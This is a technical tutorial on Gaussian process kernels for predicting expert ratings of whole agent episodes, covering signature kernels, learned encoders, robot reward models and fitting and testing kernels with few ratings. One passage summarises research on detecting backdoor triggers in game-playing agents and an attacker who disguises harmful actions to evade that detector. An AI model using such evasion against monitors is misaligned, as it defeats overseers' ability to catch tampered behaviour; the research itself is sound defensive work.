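Nobody seems to have published a Gaussian process with a signature kernel that predicts people's ratings of whole episodes, but researchers have used signatures for related problems in control and reinforcement learning. *Signatures Meet Dynamic Programming* (2023) uses the signature kernel to measure how closely a planned path follows a reference path. This scores whole trajectories, but it doesn't learn from ratings because the reference path defines what is good. *Path Signatures for Diversity in Probabilistic Trajectory Optimisation* (2023) uses the kernel to keep a robot's candidate plans different from one another. *From Path Signatures to Sequential Modeling* (2026) uses signature terms as input for a model that learns behaviour from recorded data.

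*Anticipatory Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer, because it fits the reward of a whole trajectory as a weighted sum of signature terms, with a penalty on the size of the weights. The rewards are known outcomes of historical or simulated trajectories. A policy's expected score is the same weighted sum applied to the average signature of its episodes, so the episodes don't have to be scored separately. This no longer holds under cosine normalisation, which divides each signature by its own norm.

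*Signature Approach for Contextual Bandits with Nonlinear and Path-dependent Rewards* (Guo, He and Li, 2026) comes closest to learning from ratings. In each round, its algorithm is given a recent stretch of data, chooses one of K actions and receives a noisy reward that depends on the whole stretch. For each action, it uses ridge regression to predict the reward as a weighted sum of signature terms, then picks the action with the highest plausible reward.

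After T rounds, with D signature terms, the total shortfall is at most of order D√(KT) + εT√D, where ε is the error from cutting off the signature at a finite level. The second term grows in proportion to T, so if the chosen levels can't represent the reward, the bound allows a loss in every round that more data won't remove.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, temperature sensors, sleep recordings and hospital staffing, and it did better than linear and kernel methods that don't use signatures. In the staffing task, the program chose the number of nurses for the coming week from recent emergency visits, and its reward depended on how far that number was from demand. All the rewards came from formulas, so the tests didn't include drifting standards or differences between raters.

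## Using a trained network's embedding of the episode

A signature applies the same formula to every task. A neural network can instead learn what to compute from thousands of recorded episodes, including those that nobody has rated. Such a network is an encoder, and the fixed-length vector it produces from an episode is an embedding. Building a kernel from one usually takes four steps:

1. Run the encoder on every step of the episode, for example on each camera frame or each entry in a log.
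2. Pool the resulting vectors over time into a single vector, often by averaging them.
3. Standardise the coordinates of that vector and, if there are thousands of them, reduce them to a few.
4. Apply a standard kernel, such as the squared exponential, to the result.

The kernel is valid for any fixed encoder, even an untrained one, because it applies a valid kernel to the vectors the encoder produces. But the encoder must give an episode the same vector every time. Some networks add random noise to their output, and if a program draws new noise for every comparison, the kernel matrix may not be a valid covariance matrix. Computing each embedding once and storing it avoids this.

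As with hand-chosen features, two episodes that have the same embedding always get the same predicted score.

### What the embedding keeps

An encoder keeps the information its training task requires. An autoencoder is trained to compress and rebuild a recording, so it keeps whatever varies most, which may be the lighting. A network trained to predict who wins a game keeps information about who is likely to win and can discard playing style. General-purpose image and text encoders keep what distinguishes pictures or sentences on the internet. None of these encoders is trained on the expert's opinion.

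Pooling can lose information too. Average pooling with a linear kernel gives the averaged sum kernel again, with the dot product of two step embeddings as the kernel on states. This kernel ignores order and dilutes rare events, although broken glass that stays in view is diluted less because it appears in many frames.

A sequence encoder can keep the order. The simplest kind is a recurrent network, which reads the steps one at a time and updates a memory h. Suppose the memory is a single number that halves at each step before adding the new position:

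hₜ = ½ hₜ₋₁ + xₜ, with h₀ = 0

For A, the memory takes the values 0, 1 and 2.5. The table compares the final memory with the average position, using a squared exponential kernel with length-scale 1 and the usual prior and noise.

| Embedding | A | B | C | D | Score of B (standard deviation) | Score of C (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average position | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.33 | 5.5 (0.77) | 6.9 (0.89) |
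| Final memory | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 7.7 (0.95) | 3.3 (1.52) |

The recurrent encoder separates A from C. B's pause leaves the final memory unchanged, but only because B waits at position 0, where the memory stays at zero. A pause at position 1 would raise the final memory to 2.75. Training would replace the ½ with thousands of learned weights, which would make it much harder to tell which pauses matter.

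### Scaling, cosine similarity and frozen encoders

The squared exponential kernel adds up squared differences over all coordinates, so a coordinate with a large spread can dominate the sum. Standardising gives every coordinate the same variance. We can calculate the variances from all the recorded episodes, including unrated ones. But coordinates containing only noise then count as much as useful ones.

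A text encoder's embedding can have thousands of coordinates, so distances between episodes may vary too little to be informative, as with the 100 policy parameters of the simulated arm. The problem is less severe when the coordinates are correlated, as they usually are. Principal component analysis uses the correlations by keeping only the few directions in which the episodes vary most. But those directions may describe the camera angle, and the analysis may discard the direction that would reveal a slipping grasp.

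Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. For vectors u and v of length 1, |u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so the squared exponential becomes

k = σ² exp( −(1 − cos(u, v)) / ℓ² )

This is still a valid kernel. The choice between cosine similarity and ordinary distance matters most after averaging. Suppose a gripper's embedding is (1, 0) over the left bin, (0, 1) over the right bin, and (0.71, 0.71) halfway between them. A robot that splits its time equally between the bins has an average embedding of (0.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction as the embedding of a robot that hovers in the middle. The two episodes therefore have a cosine similarity of 1, as identical episodes would, but the ordinary distance between them is 0.29.

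A frozen encoder leaves only a few kernel settings to fit, so it suits a small set of ratings. If the encoder is trained together with the Gaussian process, it can learn to keep the details that help predict the ratings. But with only a few ratings, it can fit them perfectly by memorising which episodes scored well. Most of the methods below avoid this by training on simulations or plentiful labels first.

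### Networks trained on simulated trajectories

In *Deep Kernels for Optimizing Locomotion Controllers*, Antonova, Rai and Atkeson (2017) trained networks to replace the hand-designed gait score for the two-legged robot ATRIAS. They compared two training targets and, in both cases, applied a squared exponential kernel to the network's output.

The first target was the cost of each controller in a short simulation. They ran 20,000 settings of a 5-parameter controller and trained the network to predict

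score = log( 1 + exp(c − cost) )

where c is the average cost of the settings that walked. If c is 10, costs of 60 and 95 both give a score of practically zero, while costs of 2 and 5 give about 8 and 5. The kernel therefore groups all the bad controllers together but still separates good ones from excellent ones.

On the real robot, this kernel found the best settings on the second trial in all three runs. About one setting in six produced a walk at the slow target speed, and an ordinary kernel on the parameters found a stable walk on the third or fourth trial, so the task left little room for improvement. In a harder test with changing speeds, the learned kernel succeeded within 10 trials in every run, while the ordinary kernel was still unreliable after 20. The team had laid new flooring before testing the learned kernel, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

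A kernel on predicted cost treats two controllers as identical if they have the same predicted cost, even if one lurches and the other walks smoothly. The second target, an eight-number summary of the simulated walk like the one Rai and colleagues used, preserves more of the differences between controllers. The test used a simulated walker with 16 parameters, and fewer than 2 per cent of parameter settings made it walk. With a smooth cost function, over 90 per cent of runs using the network-based kernel found a walking controller within 25 trials, while the ordinary kernel took more than 90 trials to reach that rate. With a cost that jumps when the robot falls, 70 per cent of runs using the network-based kernel succeeded within 100 trials, compared with one run in 50 for the ordinary kernel.

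Someone still has to choose the eight numbers. Antonova, Rai and colleagues (2019) removed that step in *Bayesian Optimization in Variational Latent Spaces with Dynamic Compression* by using a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a recording into a probability distribution over short codes and learns to rebuild the recording from them. They simulated 500,000 trajectories per robot, most 1,000 steps long, and compressed each into a "latent path" of three points with three coordinates each. Recurrent networks trained slowly and often failed, so they used convolutions, which slide a small filter along the recording. Another network predicts the latent path from a controller's parameters, so the kernel can compare controllers without running them.

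They considered applying the behaviour-based kernel of Wilson and colleagues to the distributions over latent paths. But the autoencoder underestimated the spread of these distributions, so they instead applied a squared exponential kernel to the average paths alone. This also makes the kernel valid.

Dynamic compression multiplies each latent path by 1 − y, where y is the predicted fraction of time the robot spends in undesirable states, such as tipping over. Two controllers that spend 90 per cent of their time in such states end up ten times closer together, so the search wastes fewer trials on telling failures apart. The rule pulls all failures towards zero, so a good controller whose latent path is already near zero would look like one of them.

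In all five runs on a real six-legged robot with an 11-parameter controller, the full method found parameter settings that made the robot walk at least 1.5 metres, taking at most 10 trials after two random ones. The ordinary kernel succeeded in two of five runs. Two of 60 random settings made the robot walk that far. At this rate, 12 random trials would include at least one success in about a third of runs, so the ordinary kernel did about as well as chance.

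In simulation with 27 parameters, the autoencoder without dynamic compression was no better than an ordinary kernel on the six-legged robot. Antonova and colleagues point out that a small latent space doesn't guarantee an improvement, even when it contains enough information to rebuild the recording. But on a simulated arm that had to push two tall objects across a table without tipping them over, this version beat the ordinary kernel and caught up with the full method after about 15 trials. The full method also beat the ordinary kernel on the real arm, despite large differences between the simulator and the robot.

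These experiments compare controllers, not recorded episodes. To score a recording, we could run the encoder on it directly and put the nine numbers into a kernel. Dynamic compression would then be risky because it makes a near miss hard to distinguish from a disaster, and an expert might rate the two very differently.

### Recurrent encoders trained on final rewards

If many episodes have a known outcome, the encoder and the Gaussian process can learn from it together. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, did this to find out which steps of a game decide its result. A recurrent network reads the states and actions and produces a memory hₜ of four or eight numbers after each step. A small additional network turns the last memory into an embedding e of the whole episode. The Gaussian process then gives every step a hidden value fₜ, and the covariance between step t of one episode and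 step u of another has a step part and an episode part:

a² k₁(hₜ, h′ᵤ) + b² k₂(e, e′)

Both k₁ and k₂ are squared exponentials. When the outcome is a number, the model predicts it as Σ wₜfₜ plus noise, with one learned weight wₜ for each step number. Adding up the covariances gives the kernel between two whole episodes:

K(τ, τ′) = a² Σₜ Σᵤ wₜ wᵤ k₁(hₜ, h′ᵤ) + b² (Σₜ wₜ)² k₂(e, e′)

The first term is the sum kernel with a weight on each step, applied to memories instead of states. Since a memory depends on what came before, this term can separate A from C. The second term is an ordinary kernel on episode embeddings, but it disappears if the weights sum to zero. A delay moves every later event to a step with a different weight, so the model may treat the same action differently at step 50 and step 60.

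Training adjusts the encoder, kernel settings and weights together to make the observed outcomes likely. With tens of thousands of episodes of up to 200 steps each, the full kernel matrix would have millions of rows. Guo and colleagues approximate it with 100 to 600 "inducing points", reference points in the embedding space whose values stand in for the full dataset.

The table compares EDGE with a recurrent network that has an attention layer but no Gaussian process. For the first three games, the scores are the percentage of wins and losses predicted correctly, and for the last two, they are the average error in predicting the total reward.

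| Game | Training episodes | EDGE | Recurrent network with attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 21,500 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 31,900 | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Kick-And-Defend | 31,500 | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| CartPole | 29,500 | 0.00007 | 0.006 |
| Pendulum | 28,000 | 0.009 | 0.005 |

The supplement to *EDGE* claims the lowest error on both CartPole and Pendulum, but in its own figures three of the four alternatives have lower error on Pendulum. With this many labels, the Gaussian process adds little accuracy in most of the games, but it does seem to help locate important steps. When the researchers forced the Pong agent to act randomly at the 30 steps that EDGE rated most important overall, its win rate fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 30 for the best alternative. The differences were small in the other two games.

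Nobody will rate 20,000 episodes, so we could train the encoder on wins and losses, freeze it, and fit a new kernel on e to a dozen ratings. Whether this works depends on how closely the ratings follow the result. In Pong and Kick-And-Defend, the episode embeddings formed two clusters, one of wins and one of losses. If the expert gives an elegant win a 9 and a lucky one a 5, their embeddings may be so close together that the model predicts about 7 for both. Training the encoder on other outcomes that a computer can measure, such as energy use, time taken and the number of collisions, as well as who won, would help.

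*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) reuses EDGE's kernel to detect backdoors, hidden flaws that make an agent fail when it encounters a trigger chosen by an attacker. It fits the model to 20,000 normal episodes and flags steps where the model's variance is high. The encoder needs a complete episode, so *PolicyGuard* attaches the endings of recorded episodes to what the agent has done so far and averages the variance over these combinations, leaving out extreme values. A tampered step gets a higher variance than a normal one about 86 per cent of the time. This is encouraging for using the variance to spot unfamiliar behaviour, though the model was fitted to 20,000 episodes.

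Guo and Huang also tested an attacker who knows about the detector. They altered harmful actions until the model's variance for them matched its variance for normal ones, which shows that harmful behaviour can have low variance. They couldn't train an agent to use these actions reliably without damaging its normal play or raising the variance again. But an ordinary failure might have low variance without anyone trying to hide it.

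### Pretrained text and image encoders

Pretrained encoders need no simulator or task labels. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, tested them on logs from AI agents that handle customer service, call software functions or diagnose simulated patients. They used a frozen text encoder to convert each action and environment response into 3,072 numbers. They left out the agent's written reasoning, which added no useful information. For each task, they trained a classifier on about 33 labelled runs to predict whether other runs of the same task succeeded.

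The table gives the chance that a method ranks a successful run above a failed one, averaged over three language models. A random ranking would score 0.5.

| Benchmark | Average embedding, nearest group | Average embedding, squared exponential | Pairs of consecutive states | Trained sequence encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer service | 0.871 | 0.910 | 0.901 | 0.935 |
| Function calls | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
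| Diagnosis | 0.764 | 0.798 | 0.731 | 0.808 |

The second method follows the four-step recipe but skips the third step and classifies with a support vector machine. It is a strong baseline, slightly behind the trained encoder on two benchmarks and level with it on the other. Replacing the support vector machine with a Gaussian process would keep the same measure of similarity and add a variance to each prediction.

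The trained encoder, Precog-RM, is a small transformer, a network that compares all the steps of a run with one another, and it averages its outputs into 128 numbers. Its training imitates how it will be used. Each round takes four successful and four failed runs of one task as examples, then adjusts the encoder so that other runs of that task end up closer to the average of the group they belong to. The encoder needs no further training on a new task.

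This works much better when labels are scarce. With one success and one failure, Precog-RM beats the best alternative by 0.06 to 0.12. With two of each, it matches or beats the alternatives with eight. This performance relies on 50 labelled runs per model for each of many related tasks, and it also depends on which agents produced those runs. Encoders trained on one language model's runs scored 0.86 on new tasks performed by that model, but averaged 0.79 for the other two models.

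Precog-RM has no information about the order of the steps, so it would give A and C the same embedding. Order mattered for one language model on the function-call benchmark, where a classifier using pairs of consecutive states scored 0.948 and Precog-RM 0.873.

*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) applied linear ridge regression to features of 311,719 image frames from 1,400 robot trajectories. The target was 0 for every frame of a failed attempt and rose towards 1 as a successful attempt approached its end. The table shows the share of the target's variation that each encoder's features explained.

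| Features | New trajectories, known tasks | New tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA (robot policy) | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Pi0.5 (robot policy) | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 (image encoder) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP (image encoder) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Pi0 (robot policy) | 0.30 | 0.07 |

The random projection is worth including as a baseline in any test of an encoder, since it scored 0.56 without any learning, compared with the encoder's 0.67. Features from Pi0 did worse than random ones, so training on robots doesn't guarantee useful features. These results are for single frames, not whole episodes.

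Researchers already fit Gaussian processes to pretrained embeddings of other inputs. *ProEval* (2026) uses them to predict how well an AI system will do on individual test questions. It describes a linear kernel on text embeddings but uses a Matérn kernel in its experiments. In *Bayesian Active Learning with Gaussian Processes Guided by LLM Relevance Scoring* (2026), a language model scores a few documents for relevance to a search, and a Gaussian process predicts the scores of the rest. Rating a few episodes and predicting the others is the same kind of problem, except that an episode's embedding has to be pooled over hundreds of steps.

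The choice of encoder may matter more than the method for estimating uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared such methods for reward models, which predict how people will judge a language model's answers. The size of the underlying network and its starting weights had the largest effect on performance.

### Robot reward models

Some networks score a robot video directly, without a kernel. *RoboJev* (2026) combines a frozen image encoder with a lightly retrained language model to judge whether an attempt succeeded. It also describes RoboCLIP, which uses a frozen encoder to turn an instruction or a demonstration video into a reward for a whole trajectory.

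*RoboReward* (2026) comes closer to an expert's rating because it grades a whole video from 1 to 5. Its 8-billion-parameter model had the best overall accuracy of 22 models, including much larger general-purpose ones, on a benchmark with labels checked by people. The general-purpose models' accuracy varied a lot between robots and scenes. More accurate reward models also led to better robot learning, both in simulation and on real robots.

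The prompt for RoboReward, reproduced in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), includes the instruction to judge "only the final state without time limits". The resulting score has the same limits as the kernel on final position, so a robot that hits a person on the way to placing a cup correctly could still get a 5.

Such a grade can be useful even if the expert cares about more than the final state. We can rescale it and use it as the Gaussian process's prior mean, in place of the constant 5. The model then uses the ratings only to learn where the expert disagrees with the grade. The kernel should describe what the grade leaves out, such as the route or the forces. If the same video embedding supplies both the grade and the kernel, the model has no new information for correcting the grade.

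### Testing pairs that look alike

A robot may hold a box firmly in one recording and be about to drop it in another. The videos could look almost identical while the expert rates them 8 and 2. Text has the same problem, since the log of an agent refunding order 4127 differs by two digits from the log of it refunding order 4172.

The kernel shows how serious the problem is before the expert rates anything. If two episodes' scores each have prior variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the difference between them has prior standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)). The table shows the model's predictions for σ = 3 after the expert rates the two episodes 8 and 2, with the usual noise.

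| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the difference | Predicted scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 7.5 and 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 6.4 and 3.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 5.2 and 4.8 |

At a correlation of 0.99, a six-point difference between two episodes' ratings is 14 standard deviations from the model's prediction. The model therefore attributes the difference to noise, even though the expert has just rated both episodes.

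One way to test an encoder is to collect about ten pairs of episodes that should look alike but deserve different ratings. For grasps, the robot can lift the same object many times, and a gentle nudge after each lift shows whether the grip was stable. Each pair contains a stable grasp and an unstable one with the same object, camera position and duration, and both recordings end before the nudge. The expert rates all the recordings in random order, and some of them twice. If the expert also can't tell from the recordings which grasps were stable, the encoder isn't the problem.

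The next step is to compare the distance within each pair with the distance between two stable grasps. If the stable grasps are just as far apart, the encoder responds to irrelevant variation at least as strongly as to the quality of the grip. Shortening the length-scale would then separate good grasps from each other as much as from bad ones.

A small difference between embeddings can still be useful if its direction is consistent, so measuring distance alone isn't enough. A second check adapts the matched comparison by Zhang and colleagues, who compared pairs of frames from the same task and time step so that a model couldn't succeed just by recognising the task or the elapsed time. The features from Pi0.5 put about 92 per cent of these pairs in the right order.

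The Gaussian process can be tested on whole episodes by leaving out one pair at a time, fitting it to the other ratings, and checking whether it gives the better grasp the higher score. A tie counts as half a correct pair. With ten pairs, guessing would get at least nine right about 1 per cent of the time and at least seven right about 17 per cent, so seven correct pairs are weak evidence.

If the encoder fails, one can repeat the test with the embedding of the last few frames instead of the whole episode. An improvement suggests that pooling diluted the difference. If there is none, the remaining options are to try another encoder or add a measurement that the video doesn't contain, such as fingertip force. For example, if the video kernel gives two grasps a correlation of 0.99 and a kernel on fingertip force gives them 0.5, the product of the kernels is about 0.5. This raises the predicted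 gap between the grasps from half a point to about five points.

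## Fitting a kernel to few ratings and testing it

The toy predictions use convenient settings for the prior, the noise and the kernel. On a real task the settings have to come from somewhere, and 10 to 100 ratings are too few to learn all of them reliably. A workable procedure is:

1. Have the expert rate five to ten episodes twice, and estimate the noise variance from the disagreements.
2. Compute the kernel matrix for all the recorded episodes, rated or not, and check it for faults.
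3. Set the length-scale to the median distance between episodes, then adjust it using a prior and the ratings.
4. Predict ratings that the model hasn't used, leaving out whole policies at a time.
5. Compare the errors with those of a simple baseline.

As a rough guide, with 10 ratings it's best to keep the length-scale at the median distance. With 30, we can fit one length-scale and the signal variance. Fitting separate length-scales for several features takes closer to 100 ratings.

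### Rating noise from repeats

Two ratings of the same episode have the same underlying score, so their difference is pure noise, with variance 2s². If the expert rates n episodes twice and the differences are d₁, …, dₙ, the estimate is

s² = (d₁² + … + dₙ²) / 2n

Differences of 1, 0, 2, −1 and 1 give s² = 0.7, a standard deviation of 0.84. With only five pairs, the 95 per cent interval for that standard deviation is wide, from 0.5 to 2.1. Ten pairs with the same estimate would narrow it to 0.6 to 1.5.

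The expert should see the repeats long after the originals, because remembering the first ratings would make the noise look too small. If the second ratings are mostly lower, the expert's scale has probably drifted, and we should subtract the average difference from each difference before squaring it.

Without repeat ratings of the same episode, noise can look like real differences between episodes. If every pair of rated episodes is far apart, the matrix K + s²I is just (σ² + s²)I, so the ratings only provide information about the sum σ² + s². A consistent expert rating episodes of very different quality could give the same ratings as an erratic expert rating equally good ones.

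When the features miss something the expert responds to, a fit with the noise fixed at 0.7 may choose a very short length-scale to explain the differences between ratings. It is better to add a variance τ² to k(x, x) for each distinct episode and leave the covariances between different episodes unchanged. This term represents what the features miss. Rating an episode again averages away the noise but not this term.

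### What the marginal likelihood rewards

The usual way to choose the other settings is to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density that the model gave to the observed ratings before seeing them. Write M for K + s²I and r for the list of ratings minus the prior mean. With n ratings,

log p(y) = −½ rᵀM⁻¹r − ½ log|M| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term measures data fit. It is very negative if similar episodes have very different ratings. The second term penalizes complexity. The determinant |M| is large if the model allows many different lists of ratings, as it does with a short length-scale, and each possible list then gets less probability. The third term is a constant.

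Williams (2006), in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, writes the log marginal likelihood as the log probability of the first rating, plus that of the second given the first, and so on. The marginal likelihood is therefore higher for settings that would have predicted each rating well from the ones before it.

The table below shows the two terms for A and D, with the kernel on final position. The likelihoods are relative to the first row, and the last column gives the predicted score of an unrated episode that ends at position 3.

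| Length-scale | Data fit | Complexity term | Relative likelihood | Episode ending at 3 (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −0.90 | −2.30 | 1 | 5.4 (2.98) |
| 1 | −1.02 | −2.30 | 0.89 | 6.8 (2.45) |
| 2 | −1.98 | −2.13 | 0.40 | 8.3 (1.55) |
| 4 | −4.37 | −1.80 | 0.05 | 7.8 (1.18) |

The likelihood is highest as the length-scale approaches zero, where no episode carries information about any other. This happens only because the two ratings differ. If the expert had given both episodes an 8, the best length-scale would be infinite. The likelihood is also nearly the same for the first two rows, and not low enough in the third to rule it out, although the prediction rises from 5.4 to 8.3.

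In an example from *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters* (Rasmussen, 2016), a short length-scale fits the data almost exactly, but a longer one has a higher marginal likelihood. More data usually helps. *Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters* (2022) points out that when data are sparse or noisy, the likelihood can have flat ridges or no clear maximum. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) warns that the chosen settings can then make the model overconfident, because the true length-scale may be shorter than the fitted one.

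A simple precaution is to average over several length-scales instead of picking one. If the four in the table are equally plausible beforehand, we weight each one's prediction by the likelihood of the ratings under that length-scale. The episode ending at 3 then gets a predicted score of 6.5 with a standard deviation of 2.8, which includes the variation between the four predictions.

### Median distances and priors

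The median-distance rule sets ℓ to the median distance between pairs of recorded episodes. It needs no ratings, so it can use thousands of episodes. With a squared exponential kernel, half of all pairs then have a correlation above 0.61. The rule prevents the worst choices of ℓ, but it ignores what the expert cares about. It also fails if so many episodes have identical features that the median distance is zero.

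For the four toy episodes, the median distance between final positions is 2. Changing the length-scale ℓ from 1 to 2 lowers B's score only from 7.7 to 7.3, but it raises the score of an episode ending at 5 from 5.0 to 6.7. The length-scale matters most for episodes unlike any that the expert has rated.

A prior on the length-scale keeps it from becoming extreme while still letting the ratings change it. *Bayes Factor Testing of Linear and Nonlinear Effects in Additive Gaussian Process* (2026) rescales each input to a range of 1 and uses an inverse-gamma prior with shape 3 and scale 0.8. This prior has a median of 0.3 and puts about 1 per cent of its probability below 0.1 and 5 per cent above 1. We then maximise the likelihood multiplied by the prior density. For A and D this gives a length-scale of 0.4 in the original units, which is the peak of the prior, because the likelihood from these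 two ratings is flat there.

That prior suits a single input. Distances grow as we add features, so a length-scale shared by many features must be longer. *ALABI* (2026), a package for fitting Gaussian processes to slow calculations, adds a penalty that depends on the number of dimensions. If the kernel uses one overall distance between episodes, we can centre the prior on the median distance.

Limiting both the length-scale and the noise works better than limiting either alone, at least for very small datasets. In *Gaussian process modelling of multiple short time series*, Topa and Honkela (2012) fitted curves to simulated datasets of 5 to 15 noisy points, with 1,000 datasets of each size. They kept the length-scale to at least 0.82 times the spacing between points, and the noise variance between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often each approach gave the highest probability to the true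 curve.

| Limits | 5 points | 15 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2% | 12% |
| Length-scale only | 1% | 13% |
| Noise only | 28% | 35% |
| Both | 69% | 41% |

The noise limits contained the true value of 0.09, so this test assumes good information about the noise, which repeated ratings can provide. The factor of 0.82 applies to points along a line, not to distances between episodes.

If the first few ratings happen to be similar, the fit may also set the signal variance σ² close to zero. The model then gives every unrated episode nearly the same score with almost no uncertainty. Konyushkova and colleagues used priors to prevent this when they had only a few test runs, but didn't need the priors when they also had off-policy estimates for every policy.

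Default priors in software may not be safe. *Influence of Prior Distributions on Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Inference* (Mutoh and Heo, 2025) compared six common priors, drawing random samples of the length-scale instead of choosing one value. On a problem from electrostatics, the 95 per cent intervals from one inverse-gamma prior contained the truth nearly 95 per cent of the time with one sampling method and about 40 per cent of the time with another. The sampling method shouldn't matter once a sampler has run long enough, so at least one of the samplers probably hadn't run long enough. For a single length-scale, averaging over a grid of values avoids this problem.

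### Leaving out one rating

To test the model, we can hide one rating, predict it from the others, and repeat this for every rating. This doesn't require refitting the model n times. Write P for M⁻¹. The joint density of the ratings is proportional to exp(−½ rᵀPr). If we hold every rating fixed except yᵢ, the terms in the exponent that contain rᵢ are

−½ Pᵢᵢ rᵢ² − rᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ rⱼ, with the sum over all j except i

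This describes a Gaussian with variance 1/Pᵢᵢ, whose mean is minus the sum divided by Pᵢᵢ. The sum equals (Pr)ᵢ − Pᵢᵢrᵢ, so the prediction for rating i is

μᵢ = yᵢ − (Pr)ᵢ / Pᵢᵢ

vᵢ = 1 / Pᵢᵢ

One matrix inversion gives all n predictions. The variance already includes rating noise, because we are predicting the number that the expert wrote down.

For episode A, Pᵢᵢ is 0.1015 and (Pr)ᵢ is 0.3416, so the prediction is 8 − 3.37 = 4.6, with a standard deviation of 3.1. The prediction for D is 5.4, with the same standard deviation. The actual ratings, 8 and 2, are both about 1.1 standard deviations from their predictions, so they neither contradict nor support the model. Guessing 5 for both, with a standard deviation of 3.2, would have given the ratings slightly higher probability.

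The two predictions are also in the wrong order, which is an extreme case of a general problem with leave-one-out tests. If a model ignores the episodes and predicts the average of the remaining ratings, its predictions are in exactly the reverse order of the true ratings, because hiding a high rating lowers the average and hiding a low one raises it. A useless model can therefore have a rank correlation of −1 instead of 0. Fixing the prior mean in advance reduces this effect.

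The formulas also assume that the settings don't depend on the hidden rating. If we fit the length-scale to all the ratings, the test makes the predictions look a little more accurate than they are. We can avoid this by refitting the length-scale each time we hide a rating, which takes little time with 20 episodes.

Choosing the settings that give the best leave-one-out results works poorly with few ratings. Sundararajan and Keerthi's *Predictive Approaches For Choosing Hyperparameters in Gaussian Processes* compares ways of choosing them on simulated measurements of an electrical circuit. With 50 training examples from one of its two problems, using the likelihood with a prior gave a scaled error of 0.25, and using the likelihood alone gave 0.26. Maximising the leave-one-out probability gave 0.33, and minimising the squared leave-one-out error gave 0.42. With 200 examples, all four errors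 were between 0.11 and 0.13. Williams adds that leave-one-out squared error ignores the predicted variances, so it can't be used to set the overall scale of the kernel.

### How much 20 ratings can show

Rank correlation is the natural measure when the scores only have to pick out the better episodes. Predictive log-likelihood is the average log density the model assigns to the hidden ratings, so it also tests the variances. Interval coverage is the share of ratings inside the model's 95 per cent intervals. The table shows how uncertain each measure is when the 20 predictions are roughly independent.

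| Measure | Chance variation with 20 ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Rank correlation | A useless kernel usually scores between −0.45 and 0.45. An observed 0.6 is compatible with true values from about 0.2 to 0.8. |
| Predictive log-likelihood | Even for a correct model, the average varies by about ±0.3. |
| 95% interval coverage | A correct model covers 17 or fewer of the 20 ratings about 8% of the time. |

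Coverage is the least informative of the three. A model whose "95 per cent" intervals cover only 85 per cent of ratings would still cover 18 or more out of 20 about 40 per cent of the time. A better check is to divide each error by its predicted standard deviation and average the squares. The average should be close to 1. With 20 ratings, a correct model gives a value between 0.5 and 1.7 about 95 per cent of the time.

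To compare two kernels, we should calculate the difference in log-likelihood for each episode and average the differences. Some ratings are hard to predict with any kernel, and taking differences removes much of that shared variation. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, their average over 20 ratings has a standard error of 0.09, so an average difference of 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

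Trying many kernels makes lucky results more likely. If ten unrelated and useless kernels are tested on the same 20 ratings, the best one will have a rank correlation of about 0.35 on average. It is therefore safer to pick two or three candidates based on knowledge of the task, and to check the best one on ratings not used to choose it.

### Holding out whole policies

Episodes from the same policy, or from neighbouring snapshots of one training run, often look alike. If a random split puts some of these in the training data and others in the test, the model can rely on near copies to predict the test ratings. With the toy settings, the predicted standard deviation of a hidden rating is 1.4 if an identical episode has been rated and 3.2 if nothing similar has. A random split therefore mostly tests predictions for near copies rather than for the unfamiliar episodes a new policy produces.

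Ginsbourger and Schärer (2021), in *Fast calculation of Gaussian Process multiple-fold cross-validation residuals and their covariances*, demonstrate the problem with 20 points arranged in ten close pairs. Leaving out one point at a time revealed almost none of the model's errors, because the model could always predict the missing point from the other point in its pair. Leaving out both points of a pair revealed far more. On a groundwater pollution problem with 25 clusters of five points, leaving out whole clusters also led to a better length-scale.

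Their formula for a group g is a direct extension of the one for a single rating. Let P_gg be the block of P for the episodes in the group. The prediction errors are then

e_g = (P_gg)⁻¹ (Pr)_g

and their covariance matrix is (P_gg)⁻¹.

For rated episodes, each group should contain all the episodes from one policy, or from one training run if its snapshots behave alike. In the humanoid experiment of Konyushkova and colleagues, snapshots trained with the same settings formed smaller blocks within each algorithm's block of the distance matrix. Grouping can matter a lot, since the surgical predictions were much worse for new surgeons.

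If the agent will keep learning, the model will have to score behaviour that the agent hasn't learned yet. So we should also test the model by fitting it to ratings from early in training and predicting the later ones.

Testing by group reduces the effective amount of data. Twenty ratings from five policies cover only five independent policies, and the rank correlation across five policy averages has a standard deviation of 0.5 by chance alone. It also helps to calculate the correlation within each policy, because a kernel that ranks the policies well may still fail to separate a policy's good episodes from its bad ones.

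### Common faults

Most faults show up in the kernel matrix or in a comparison with a very simple model.

| Fault | Symptom | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarities all near 0 | Unrated episodes all get the prior mean and the prior standard deviation | Lengthen the length-scale or use fewer features |
| Similarities all near 1 | Every score is close to the average rating, with a small standard deviation | Shorten the length-scale or centre the kernel |
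| Episode length predicts the score | The number of steps predicts ratings as well as the kernel does | Normalise the kernel, and test it on episodes of similar length |
| Negative eigenvalues | Negative variances, or an error message when factorising the matrix | Change the kernel, or clip or shift the eigenvalues |
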